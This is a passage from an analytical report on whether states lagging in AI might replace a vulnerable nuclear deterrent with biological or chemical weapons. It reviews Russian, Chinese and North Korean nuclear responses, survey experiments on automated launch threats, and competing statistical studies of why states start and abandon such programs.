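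In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced several more weapons and blamed the American withdrawal. Two of them are nuclear-powered as well as nuclear-armed. Burevestnik is a cruise missile meant to fly far enough to go around any defence. Poseidon is a torpedo about 20 metres long that would attack coasts and ports from underwater, where missile interceptors could not reach it.

Both have taken a long time. Russia said that Burevestnik flew about 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025, but in August 2026 *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still listed nuclear-powered cruise missiles among the weapons Russia was developing. American officials linked the Burevestnik program to an explosion in August 2019 that killed at least five Russian specialists.

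Poseidon seems closer to service. In July 2026 Putin said that work on it was in its final stage, according to a report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti (Петров, 2026, *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*). The submarine designed to carry it, the *Khabarovsk*, began sea trials in August. Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌*). That would be more than twenty years after the decision that Putin blames for the weapon.

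Missile defence is a plausible but probably incomplete explanation for the two weapons. Putin himself gave it as the motive, and both weapons would avoid the defence he complained about. But Russia had well over a thousand deployed warheads facing a few dozen American interceptors, so the threat was what the United States might build later. The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo also goes back to the 1950s, when long-range missiles were unproven. Russian industry may have used American missile defence to win support for projects it already liked, as Soviet industry did with SDI.

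Poseidon is the weapon in these cases that comes closest to the less controllable kind the hypothesis predicts. In 2015 Russian state television, apparently by accident, showed a slide that described the torpedo's purpose as contaminating coastal areas so heavily that nobody could use them for a long time. Russia would still choose the target and the time of an attack, but it would have much less control over where the contamination spread.

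### China's mobile missiles, submarines and silos

China's nuclear deterrent was vulnerable for decades. In the 1990s it had about twenty missiles that could reach most of the United States, and crews had to fuel them before launch. Its only missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol. An American first strike might well have destroyed the whole long-range force, but China did not rush to enlarge it. Chinese leaders seem to have thought that an attacker could never be sure of destroying every missile.

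China worked to make its missiles harder to find. It began fielding solid-fuelled missiles on trucks in about 2006 and has since built six submarines of a newer class. Its arsenal stayed in the low hundreds of warheads until about 2020. In 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 new silos under construction in three fields in northern China. Schwartz and Horowitz write that China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035.

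Silos can help protect a country's missiles from a first strike, even though an attacker knows exactly where they are. The attacker needs at least one accurate warhead to destroy each silo and may have to hit the empty ones too. Silo missiles can also launch quickly, and the US Defense Department says China is developing the ability to launch on warning. That ability would make the missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

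The motive is clearer for the mobile missiles than for the silos. Chinese officials and strategists have complained for years about American missile defence and about conventional weapons accurate enough to destroy nuclear forces. But if the end of the ABM Treaty caused the silo building, the response took about eighteen years. The new arsenal could also serve other purposes, such as discouraging American intervention in a war over Taiwan or giving China equal standing. The Chinese government has not explained the silos, so outsiders cannot say how much of the build-up comes from fear of losing the ability to retaliate.

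### North Korea's launch law

North Korea particularly fears an attack on Kim Jong Un, who alone controls its nuclear forces. After the North's fifth nuclear test in September 2016, South Korea publicly described plans to strike the leadership in Pyongyang if the North seemed about to use nuclear weapons. An attacker that killed Kim before he gave an order might not need to find every missile.

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The law matches the threat posed by South Korea's plans so closely that a connection is hard to doubt, although it came six years after Seoul announced them.

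Nobody outside North Korea knows what "automatically" means in practice. It could mean a machine, sealed orders to a few trusted commanders, or a bluff. Passing the law was cheaper and quicker than building a submarine fleet. Unlike Perimeter, the law was public from the start, so it could frighten an attacker even if North Korea had built nothing to carry it out.

### What they gave up

All four governments looked for nuclear remedies, although none of them had only nuclear weapons. The United States has assessed that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that North Korea still has one. Both programs seem to have begun before their country's first nuclear test, so they cannot have started as replacements for a failing nuclear deterrent.

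When their deterrents looked vulnerable, the governments were more willing to give up control, usually over one part of the system. With Perimeter, Soviet leaders accepted that a junior officer might decide whether to retaliate. China appears to be accepting less time to check a warning of attack, and North Korea has threatened to launch under a prearranged plan without the leader's order. Russia has accepted wider contamination with Poseidon. Each state still chose a nuclear weapon, whose target it could pick and whose use its enemy would recognise.

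This is evidence against the second premise, but it comes from states that never ran out of nuclear remedies. The United States did not build the defence that Reagan described, and no attacker could reliably find Russia's submarines or China's truck-mounted missiles. So we have no case of a government finding that more missiles, better hiding places and looser control had all failed.

### Does automation make a threat more convincing?

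Giving up control would be a more attractive remedy if it also frightened the enemy. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but a machine that launches automatically might make it credible. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain.

Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Putin warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there but did not explicitly threaten a nuclear attack. Respondents then read a version in which he promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In some versions Putin would give the order, while in others an AI system would launch automatically. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft in Estonia, and whether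 Britain should take part in using them.

In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in 2023, respondents put the chance of a Russian launch about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. They also put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher under automation. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20 percent with automation and 11 percent without it.

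That version had stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in 2024, omitted this sentence. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment is the most relevant to governments because its 117 respondents were members of the British parliament. They thought Russian nuclear use was almost equally likely with automation (39.1 percent) and without it (38.5 percent), but they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

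The two researchers write in their 2026 article that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This fairly summarizes the first experiment but oversimplifies the results for the politicians. The scenario also involved an aggressor protecting a conquest, whereas a lagging power would be threatening to retaliate for an attack on itself, which is easier to believe even without automation. And the survey told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, but a real adversary might never know whether it was.

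Still, the results suggest that a frightened government could benefit somewhat from automating weapons it already has. The broader problem of whether an enemy would fear retaliation that nobody can control applies even more to biological weapons than to nuclear ones.

### The other options

A lagging power could try several of these at once:

| Option | What it offers | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
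| More warheads and launchers | More targets for the attacker to destroy | Takes years, and the leader may be able to add interceptors more cheaply |
| Higher alert | Some protection within days or weeks | Raises the risk of launching on a false alarm, and needs warning systems that work |
| Sabotage of the rival's AI | Slows the source of the threat | May start a war, and may come too late |
| Catching up in AI | Could narrow the gap for good | Needs chips, skilled people and time |
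| Alliance | A stronger state's nuclear umbrella, or its technology | Russia and China have no stronger ally to turn to |
| Accommodation | Removes some of the rival's reasons to attack | Leaves the state open to further demands |
| Treaty | Limits on interceptors, satellites or military AI | The leader may see no reason to sign |

Sabotage is the only one of these options that states did not really have in earlier nuclear scares. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes possible attacks ranging from hacking a training run, through covertly damaging data centres and killing researchers, to missile and even nuclear strikes. Delaney examines a claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will use such attacks to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every strategically important field. He takes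 China as the threatened state.

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American program by at least six months through sabotage or attack, for a combined chance of 42 percent. He also gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, so the chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they make attacking a rival's AI look like a serious alternative to building another weapon. Delaney thinks Russia might have even more reason to try it, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

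His main doubts are about escalation and timing. AI progress has no obvious moment that would justify an attack, so a government could keep waiting for a clearer sign. A country that expected to copy or steal the leader's advances within months might see no need to attack.

### What would have to fail first

The lagging power's leaders would have to reject or exhaust most of the options in the table before a non-nuclear replacement looked like the best choice. Even then, the replacement would not help with every failure. Russia has already chosen a nuclear way around missile defence, and a biological arsenal would also depend on working communications. A non-nuclear weapon would have an advantage mainly if the rival could find and destroy every kind of nuclear weapon but could not find the alternative, and a rival with AI that good might find the alternative too.

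The best reason to think the past may mislead us is that AI could leave states much less time to respond. Soviet planners in 1983 had more than a decade before their countermeasures needed to be ready. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would be able to strike within two to five years, which would leave its rival no time for a program like Poseidon and perhaps too little to build many new silos. He argues that sabotage works only early, because by the time the lead is large, the leader has already trained the AI that matters. He also doubts that the leader would accept a treaty that benefited only the laggard, and argues that arms control worked in the past when both sides faced similar burdens.

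A government with two years left could still raise its alert level, disperse its launchers or authorise more officers to fire. These are the quickest remedies, but they reduce the government's control over its weapons, a risk nuclear states have accepted before. A biological program begun at that point might be too late.

If a state did turn to such a weapon, it would therefore probably have to start while its nuclear deterrent still worked and the other options were still open, to guard against the deterrent failing later. Outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish this program from one that a state kept alongside its nuclear weapons for some other purpose.

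## Substitutes and complements: the statistical evidence

Two statistical studies have tried to determine whether biological programs replace nuclear weapons or merely accompany them, and they reached opposite conclusions. The answer depends on what a government would have done if it had trusted its nuclear forces. Historians can sometimes work this out from documents, but statisticians have to infer it from patterns across many countries.

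### Five reasons to want another weapon

A government that pursues another weapon is substituting only if it would have relied on nuclear weapons for the same purpose, had it possessed and trusted them.

States can want chemical or biological weapons for at least five purposes, and each predicts something different about who starts a program and when.

| Purpose | Who would start or expand a program | When |
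|---|---|---|
| Stopgap | States that want nuclear weapons and don't have them yet | During the nuclear program, with interest fading once the bomb is ready |
| Replacement | States with nuclear weapons they no longer trust | After a rival's breakthrough, or a rumour of one |
| Hedge | States whose nuclear weapons work now but may not later | Years before any failure, because of a forecast |
| Complement | States with a different job to do, such as fighting guerrillas | When that job comes up, whatever their nuclear status |
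| In-kind deterrent | States whose enemies have the same type of weapon | After an enemy acquires or uses it |

Stopgaps, replacements and hedges are all forms of substitution. An in-kind deterrent is a complement, but it has its own trigger. The argument about AI concerns replacements and hedges, whereas most of the debate about biological weapons has been about stopgaps.

Some governments have been fairly open about their purpose. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a doctoral dissertation by Poor Toulabi (2021), reports that Iraqi officials described their biological program to UN inspectors as a "stopgap measure" because a nuclear program would take so long. South Africa and Rhodesia wanted poisons for assassinations and for use against guerrillas, purposes for which nuclear weapons are useless.

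Without testimony like this, the purposes are hard to tell apart. If states that seek nuclear weapons often seek biological ones too, the biological weapons may be stopgaps or complements. A frightened government with many enemies might want every weapon it can get, each for its own purpose. Only a stopgap should lose its appeal once the nuclear weapon is ready, so a statistical test of the stopgap idea depends mostly on what states do after they acquire nuclear weapons.

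### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

The idea that biological weapons are a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In November 1945 a report to the US Secretary of War warned that many countries, large and small, could develop biological weapons without vast spending or huge factories. Poor Toulabi traces the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" to the late 1940s, and a book reviewer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* criticised it in 1949. It caught on in the 1960s, when Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen and governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

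Most of those who described chemical and biological weapons as a poor man's atomic bomb were from rich countries. In 1971 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, remarked that the idea had "never, to our knowledge, been voiced by a 'poor man'". The best-known exception came in 1988, when Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, called these weapons "poor man's atomic bombs" and said Iran should at least consider them. Iraq had been attacking Iranians with chemical weapons since 1983, and Poor Toulabi reads the remark as a case for an in-kind deterrent. A 1987 speech supports this reading. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Rafsanjani told Iranian chemical and biological warfare units that Muslims needed a "deterrent weapon" to counter the arsenal their enemies were using against them.

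By then American officials were giving the public ever higher estimates of how far chemical weapons had spread. After a secret intelligence estimate in 1983, reporters counted 13 countries with chemical weapons besides the United States, the Soviet Union and France. In 1990 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, spoke of 23 foreign countries with confirmed or suspected chemical programs and 10 that had or might have biological ones. A year later he predicted that 30 countries would have chemical weapons by 2000.

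Officials often did not make clear what they were counting. In 1989 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that about 20 countries had a chemical industry large enough to produce a significant stockpile, but that only five or six had such a stockpile. Later that year an assistant secretary of state, Richard Clarke, told a conference that 22 countries had chemical weapons "in their inventories". Within days he told reporters that these countries were suspected of having the weapons or of being capable of having them. Zanders (2000) pointed out that without an agreed definition of proliferation, people cannot agree on when it has happened.

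Poor Toulabi calls the estimates "wildly inflated". His own dates suggest that the counts were too high by about half, and that the forecasts were much worse. By his dating, 15 countries other than the United States had chemical programs in 1990, compared with Cheney's 23. Six had biological programs, compared with Cheney's 10, although he could not determine China's status. Some regional counts were accurate. Carus (1988), in *Chemical Weapons in the Middle East*, named six countries able to wage chemical warfare, and Poor Toulabi lists programs in all six at the time. But by 2000, when Cheney had expected 30 chemical powers, Poor Toulabi finds only six countries with a chemical program. (He treats a country as having given up its weapons once it has declared them and placed them under international supervision for destruction.)

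### Horowitz and Narang's test

Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang's *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014) was the first statistical test of whether countries use chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear weapons. They recorded which countries sought or had each type of weapon from 1945 to 2000, with one row per country per year and about 7,000 rows in all. By their count, 33 countries pursued chemical weapons and 31 possessed them, while 16 pursued biological weapons and 11 possessed them.

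They then estimated how a country's nuclear status affected its *hazard*, the chance that it will start a program in a given year if it has not already done so. A *hazard ratio* compares that chance for two countries that are otherwise alike. Suppose a country that is not seeking nuclear weapons has a 0.5 percent chance each year of starting a biological program. If seeking nuclear weapons has a hazard ratio of 2.6, a similar country that seeks them has a 1.3 percent chance. Over ten years, those chances grow to about 5 percent and about 12 percent. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means a lower chance.

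The results seemed to show countries using chemical and biological weapons as stopgaps while they sought nuclear ones. Countries seeking nuclear weapons were about eight times as likely as others to start seeking chemical weapons, and 2.3 times as likely to start seeking biological ones. Horowitz and Narang then added controls for income, land borders, domestic unrest, treaties and whether the country had a nuclear-armed ally. The chemical ratio fell to 4.8 but remained *statistically significant*, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a result that large. The biological ratio fell to 2.0 and was no longer significant.

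Countries that already had nuclear weapons appeared to have almost no chance of starting a chemical or biological weapons program. Horowitz and Narang concluded that nuclear weapons satisfied nearly all of the demand for chemical ones. But countries with chemical weapons were much more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, so the cheaper weapon had evidently not satisfied them. If that is right, a lagging power that built a biological weapon would probably keep trying to repair its nuclear forces.

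### Cars before houses

For countries that already had nuclear weapons, the hazard ratio for starting a chemical program was about one ten-millionth, which is too small to take at face value. A model produces a ratio that small when the event never happens in one of the groups. Poor Toulabi found that every country that acquired nuclear weapons in Horowitz and Narang's data already had chemical weapons by then, and most had biological weapons too. A country that already has a program cannot start one, so the data included almost no nuclear-armed countries that could have started a chemical program.

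If nearly everyone in a town buys a car before buying a house, homeowners will almost never buy a first car, even if owning a house doesn't reduce their interest in cars. Many nuclear states also kept their chemical weapons for decades after acquiring nuclear ones, as one would expect if the two were complements.

Toulabi also criticized the data. Horowitz and Narang had published three versions that did not match, and the one they used for their statistical analysis omitted programs in seven countries that their own article listed. When he reran the analysis with the article's list, the effect of seeking nuclear weapons on biological programs was no longer statistically significant, even without controls.

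Many of the cases were also poorly supported. The data listed several countries, including Chad, Laos and Peru, as pursuing chemical weapons from exactly 1988 to 1993. The main or only source for a number of these entries was a table by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that gave no dates and carried a warning that it was not authoritative. Horowitz and Narang listed Iraq as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, although according to one of the reports they cited, Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

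They also listed China as a possessor until 2000. Their evidence was four American government statements, collected in a 2008 list by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that China could quickly turn its chemical industry to making weapons. Those statements are evidence only that China could make chemical weapons, as could many countries with a chemical industry. The list is still in use, for instance as one of the sources for Our World in Data's *Chemical weapons* (2026).

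### The corrected data

Poor Toulabi built a new, much smaller dataset covering 1946 to 2010 by tracing each allegation to its original source. He found that 17 countries had pursued chemical weapons and 18 had possessed them, while 10 had pursued biological weapons and six had possessed them. Most of the countries he removed were in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. He also added a few cases, including Canada's chemical and biological research and Israel's biological program.

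His own method may have missed programs that states hid well, because he preferred open sources when unverified government claims conflicted with them. He lists no Iranian biological program, for example, whereas the Federation of American Scientists dates one to the end of the Iran-Iraq war. American officials were right when they accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC after an anthrax outbreak in 1979, though they could not prove it. Poor Toulabi acknowledges that missing evidence doesn't prove a country innocent, and unlike Horowitz and Narang, he explains each of his decisions.

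He then repeated their analysis, changing only the data. Where he could not establish a country's status, he used their judgment, which should have favored their conclusion. The table gives the hazard ratios from both studies, with asterisks marking those statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Nuclear status and type of program started | Horowitz and Narang, simple model | Horowitz and Narang, with controls | Poor Toulabi, simple model | Poor Toulabi, with controls |
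|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking nuclear weapons, chemical program | 8.0* | 4.8* | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Seeking nuclear weapons, biological program | 2.3* | 2.0 | 2.6* | 1.6 |
| Having nuclear weapons, chemical program | Almost 0* | Almost 0* | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Having nuclear weapons, biological program | Almost 0* | Almost 0* | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The supposed effect of having nuclear weapons has disappeared, and seeking them no longer has a significant effect on chemical programs. The two studies hardly differ on biological programs, though. In both, countries seeking nuclear weapons are more than twice as likely to start a biological program in the simple model, but the effect shrinks and loses significance once controls are added. Poor Toulabi concludes that neither seeking nor having nuclear weapons significantly affects the pursuit of chemical or biological weapons, but he overlooks his own figure of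 2.6.

He also describes the results as strong evidence that these weapons are not a poor man's atomic bomb. That overstates the results, because an effect may be statistically insignificant only because there are too few data. His standard errors imply a rough 95 percent range for each ratio, which is the set of values reasonably compatible with the data. For the effect of having nuclear weapons on biological programs in the simple model, the range is about 0.3 to 2.6, so nuclear weapons might cut the chance of a biological program by nearly three quarters or more than double it.

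The clearest pattern in his results is that chemical and biological programs tend to occur together. In the simple model, a country seeking chemical weapons is 67 times as likely as others to start seeking biological ones. This suggests that the weapons are complements, or that some governments want every weapon available, more than it suggests that one weapon replaces the other. Members of the BWC are also about 80 percent less likely to start a biological program, although some of that difference must arise because governments planning such a program have less reason to join.

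The results on poverty are less clear than he suggests. He reports that income has no substantive effect because the hazard ratio rounds to 1.000, but that ratio is for one extra dollar of income per person, and it is statistically significant for biological programs. A ratio of 1.0004 per dollar would compound to about 1.5 per thousand dollars, so the rounded figure could hide a real effect in either direction.

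### Countries with a nuclear-armed ally

One result fits a version of substitution quite well. In Poor Toulabi's model with controls, countries with a nuclear-armed ally are about 59 percent less likely than others to start a biological weapons program (hazard ratio 0.41, rough 95 percent range 0.24 to 0.70). If a nuclear umbrella removes some of the reason to want biological weapons, losing faith in it might restore that reason. The same logic would apply to a state's own nuclear weapons.

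However, the effect was not significant in Horowitz and Narang's data, where the ratio was 0.58, and it almost vanished when Poor Toulabi used the list from their article. It also applies only to biological programs. Nuclear-armed allies make no significant difference to chemical programs, perhaps because many allied states faced enemies with chemical weapons and wanted to be able to respond in kind. Allies also differ from other countries in ways the model does not measure. For example, the United States may watch its allies closely or press them to give up programs it dislikes, so their restraint could come from pressure rather than feeling safe.

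The number of cases is also tiny. Poor Toulabi's list gives a start date after 1945 for biological programs in only seven countries: France, Israel, Egypt, North Korea, Iraq, Rhodesia and South Africa. North Korea doesn't fit the pattern, because he dates its program to 1964, three years after it allied with the Soviet Union. Reclassifying one or two of these countries could change the result considerably.

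The same problem affects the rest of the statistics. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only five countries ever pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time, accounting for 60 of more than 7,000 rows. The thousands of rows in which nothing happened make the data seem much more informative than they are. Even the 60 rows provide fewer than 60 independent pieces of evidence, because a government that wanted both weapons in one year usually wanted both the next.

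A single coding decision could also affect the estimates. France was giving up its chemical stockpile in 1988 but continued some research until the CWC was ready, so Poor Toulabi lists it as "pursuing" chemical weapons from 1988 to 1993. If the model counted 1988 as the start of a program, then France, a nuclear state that was giving up chemical weapons, would have raised the estimated chance that nuclear states turn to them.

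### Losing faith in nuclear weapons

Neither study measures how much a state trusts its nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a nuclear-armed state loses that trust. Both code nuclear possession as yes or no for each country and year. The Soviet Union gets the same value in 1983, when it worried about an American first strike, as in 1975. China's value also stays the same however vulnerable its missiles were.

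The studies also record only when programs start. If a frightened nuclear state made an existing small biological program ten times larger, neither dataset would show a change. This gap is serious because many nuclear states had biological programs before they had nuclear weapons. According to Poor Toulabi, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever built biological programs that were both intended and large enough to kill on a nuclear scale. Those two countries also had the most nuclear weapons, so they had the least need for a cheaper substitute.

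A better test would follow each nuclear-armed state over time, estimate how many of its warheads its leaders expected to survive an attack, and check whether its other weapons programs grew when that number fell. Only about ten countries have had nuclear weapons, and most of the relevant records are secret, so this would be a set of case studies rather than a statistical analysis.

Evidence of substitution might also appear in when states end their weapons programs. If nuclear weapons do the same job as biological ones, a state should lose interest in biological weapons as its nuclear forces become more reliable. Some of the dates fit. Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952 and, by Poor Toulabi's dating, ended its biological program in 1956 and its chemical stockpile in 1957. France tested in 1960 and stopped its biological work in 1967. The United States gave up biological weapons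 partly because it judged that nuclear weapons were enough for strategic deterrence and would also deter a biological attack. The Soviet Union and Israel kept all three types of weapon, so reliable nuclear forces were evidently not enough to end a program. But the American decision shows that at least one government thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and a government that reasoned this way might want biological weapons back if its nuclear weapons stopped being good enough.

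## Why states start and abandon biological and chemical programs

The historical record gives little support to the two assumptions behind the idea that a state might want biological weapons back if it stopped trusting its nuclear ones. One is that the United States gave up its biological weapons mainly because it trusted its nuclear weapons. The other is that governments start programs for the opposite of the reasons they end them.

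In 1996 the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models of why states build nuclear weapons. Later writers have applied them to other weapons. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because it faces a threat it cannot meet any other way. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians want the bomb for their own reasons, such as budgets and careers, and present it to the country as a necessity. In the norms model, leaders build or refuse the bomb because of what that choice would mean for their country's identity and standing.

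Norms mostly discourage states from having biological and chemical weapons. A nuclear test can bring a country prestige, but Poor Toulabi finds that these other weapons bring only stigma. The CWC's inspectors have agreed with South Korea to call it only "an unnamed state party" when they discuss its past chemical program. Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that only the United States and Egypt ever admitted to having biological weapons while their programs were active.

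### Threats abroad and at home

The simplest explanation for a state starting a program is that an enemy has, or might have, the same weapon. *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (McCauley and Payne, 2010) says that Britain and the United States, fearing that Germany and Japan were developing biological weapons, began their own programs so they could retaliate in kind.

The Allies overestimated Germany's biological work and had little idea how large Japan's was. Cross and Carus think the American fear of Germany was partly an excuse. Leading scientists already saw biological warfare as a promising new field, and officials accepted poor intelligence because it justified a program they wanted. Sagan warned scholars about a similar mistake. When they know that a state built a weapon, they look for the threat that must have caused it, and they usually find one because most states have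 enemies.

Some governments have wanted these weapons for use at home against guerrillas and dissidents, who can't retaliate in kind and whose poisoning may pass for a natural illness. Most biological programs since 1945 belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination. This motive also explains why some programs ended. Rhodesia and South Africa closed theirs as white minority rule collapsed, partly to keep the weapons from the next government. Domestic use does not explain the huge American and Soviet programs, and a poison for killing dissidents could not replace a nuclear deterrent.

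### Scientists, institutions and new technology

Individual scientists championed many programs. Frederick Banting, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin, pressed Canada and Britain to work on biological weapons. Paul Fildes played a similar role in Britain, and Ishii Shiro in Japan. Cross and Carus find that these advocates rarely had a detailed military plan. They knew that disease could in theory serve as a weapon, won support for the idea, and left others to work out its military purpose.

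Officials may keep looking for a purpose for a program that starts this way. The U.S. Army's history of its biological program includes a chapter on adapting it to counterinsurgency during the Vietnam War, two decades after the program began. Institutions can also ignore their leaders. In Nazi Germany, the SS pursued offensive biological work although Hitler had explicitly forbidden it.

This explanation shows who pushed for a program better than why a leader agreed, since scientists propose many weapons and governments reject most of them. Scientists' lobbying may still matter a great deal in a lagging power. A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent would be looking for ideas, and scientists who already wanted a biological program would have a new argument for one. Historians might later conclude that the nuclear scare caused the program, when it had mainly helped the program's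 supporters win.

Cross and Carus reject the idea that states start biological weapons programs mainly because new technology makes the weapons easier to build or more effective. Their reason is that the number of programs has fallen while biology has advanced enormously. They count ten offensive programs in the late 1970s, the most at any one time. In 2025 the US government said that two countries, Russia and North Korea, had such programs, and it raised concerns about Iran and China.

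However, a count of programs can mislead, because a dozen people with a few poisons count the same as the Soviet program, which employed tens of thousands. That program grew while most others were closing, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade Soviet leaders that the new molecular biology had military value. So new technology may greatly enlarge the ambitions of a government already interested in these weapons, even if it does little to interest most others.

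### Useless or unthinkable?

Cross and Carus argue that states have mostly avoided biological weapons because they are not very useful. Japan's attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s were the only large-scale use in modern war. Most programs had fewer than a hundred staff and never produced an effective weapon. On this view, the BWC succeeded partly because governments will readily ban a weapon they don't want, especially if the ban improves their reputation. They add that challenges to the norm against biological weapons have grown in recent years without any increase in the number of programs.

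Other scholars, including Michelle Bentley in *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2024), put more weight on moral revulsion. Some of the best evidence for this view is how governments behave in private. In the 1960s, Canadian officials worried about the damage if the public learned of their offensive research, even though it broke no treaty.

*Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) statistically compares political leaders from 1945 to 2000 by where they had studied. Leaders who had studied in the West were less likely to pursue chemical and biological weapons. Those who had studied in a Western country with nuclear weapons were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but still less likely to pursue the other two. The paper concludes that students absorb the values of the country they study in. That would explain the result, but students in the United States, Britain or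 France might simply have learned that nuclear weapons bring power and that biological weapons do not work very well.

The argument that biological weapons have little use also has a gap. Cross and Carus reason that if these weapons were useful, states would have used them in war. That is a sensible test for a battlefield weapon but a poor one for a deterrent, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and few people conclude that nuclear weapons are useless. Cross and Carus separately argue that a state would have to announce its biological weapons to deter anyone, and that nearly universal membership of the BWC makes an announcement too damaging. But that damage comes from the law and the taboo. If enough governments stopped caring about either, one of the main reasons biological weapons cannot deter would disappear.

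McCauley and Payne argue that after talks on inspections for the BWC collapsed in 2001, governments fell back on condemning the use of biological weapons and did little to limit the ability to make them. A taboo on use might not restrain a lagging power, because its leaders could tell themselves that they were building the weapons only to deter attack.

If states avoid biological and chemical weapons mainly for moral reasons, enough fear could override those reasons. Low usefulness should be a firmer obstacle, since fear doesn't make a weapon work, but frightened leaders may be too ready to believe that the weapon will work.

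### Which causes occur together

Poor Toulabi doubts that any one of these explanations is enough, so he looked for combinations. He used *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (QCA), in which the researcher records which conditions were present in each case and software searches for the smallest combinations that always go with a given outcome. The regressions, by contrast, estimate the separate effect of each factor.

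Suppose two countries with hostile, chemically armed neighbours both started programs, but only one had serious unrest at home. If no case contradicts the pattern, the software drops unrest from the explanation and treats having such a neighbour as sufficient for starting a program. The method allows several routes to the same outcome. It also allows *causal asymmetry*, meaning that the causes of stopping a program need not be the reverse of the causes of starting one.

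He applied it to every start and end of a program between 1946 and 2010 that he could date, drawing on ten conditions that covered rivals, allies, nuclear weapons, treaties, unrest and changes of regime. The main results for biological weapons were these:

| What the state did | Conditions present | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Began seeking biological weapons | A rival with biological weapons, and little unrest at home | Egypt, France, Iraq (twice), North Korea |
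| Began seeking them | High unrest, no rival with biological weapons, no change of regime | Rhodesia, South Africa |
| Acquired them | Stronger conventional rivals, none with nuclear weapons | Israel, Iraq |
| Stopped seeking them | Its own nuclear weapons, and little unrest | Britain, France |
| Stopped seeking them | A nuclear-armed ally, and no nuclear-armed rival | Canada |
| Stopped seeking them | A change of regime | Rhodesia |
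| Gave up weapons it had | Its own nuclear weapons, and signature of the BWC | United States |
| Gave up weapons it had | A change of regime, and ratification of the BWC | South Africa |

Chemical programs looked similar. In eight of fourteen cases, a state that began seeking chemical weapons faced a rival that already had them. In four cases, unrest was high and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) did not yet exist.

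Poor Toulabi concludes that when foreign enemies drive a program, they are rarely nuclear-armed. States seem to worry more about rivals that have the weapon being pursued or a stronger army. This counts against the idea that governments see biological and chemical weapons as an answer to nuclear ones.

One result conflicts with his conclusion, but he discounts it. In the analysis of which states acquired chemical weapons, as opposed to which started to seek them, six of the ten states had a nuclear-armed rival and little unrest. He replies that all six also faced rivals with chemical weapons or stronger armies, and that the histories of countries such as Iran, which was at war with Iraq, suggest those rivals were the reason. He is probably right about Iran, but the data cannot separate the two explanations, so this part of his conclusion is based on the case histories, not on QCA.

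The method is also limited because the data include only the moments when states started or stopped programs. A country that faced a chemically armed rival for decades and never built anything is left out, so it cannot count against the pattern. There are also few cases for so many possible causes. For some outcomes he tried all 56 ways of choosing five conditions from eight and kept those that fitted best and agreed with the histories, which makes chance patterns more likely. The software even found a combination of conditions for Iraq's decision to stop its first biological effort in 1978, high unrest and no nuclear-armed rival. Iraq actually stopped because the project was badly run and making no progress.

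Only two states in the data gave up biological weapons they already had, so each of those rows describes a single country. His ten conditions, like the regressions, leave out how much a state trusted its nuclear weapons. We have to look at how individual governments made their decisions to learn how much that trust mattered.

### Britain and France

In the late 1940s, British military planners gave biological weapons research about the same priority as atomic research. Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954 and had ended its offensive biological work by 1957. The historian Brian Balmer describes British policy in these years as a drift, in which officials gradually lost interest in a biological weapon but kept funding defences against one.

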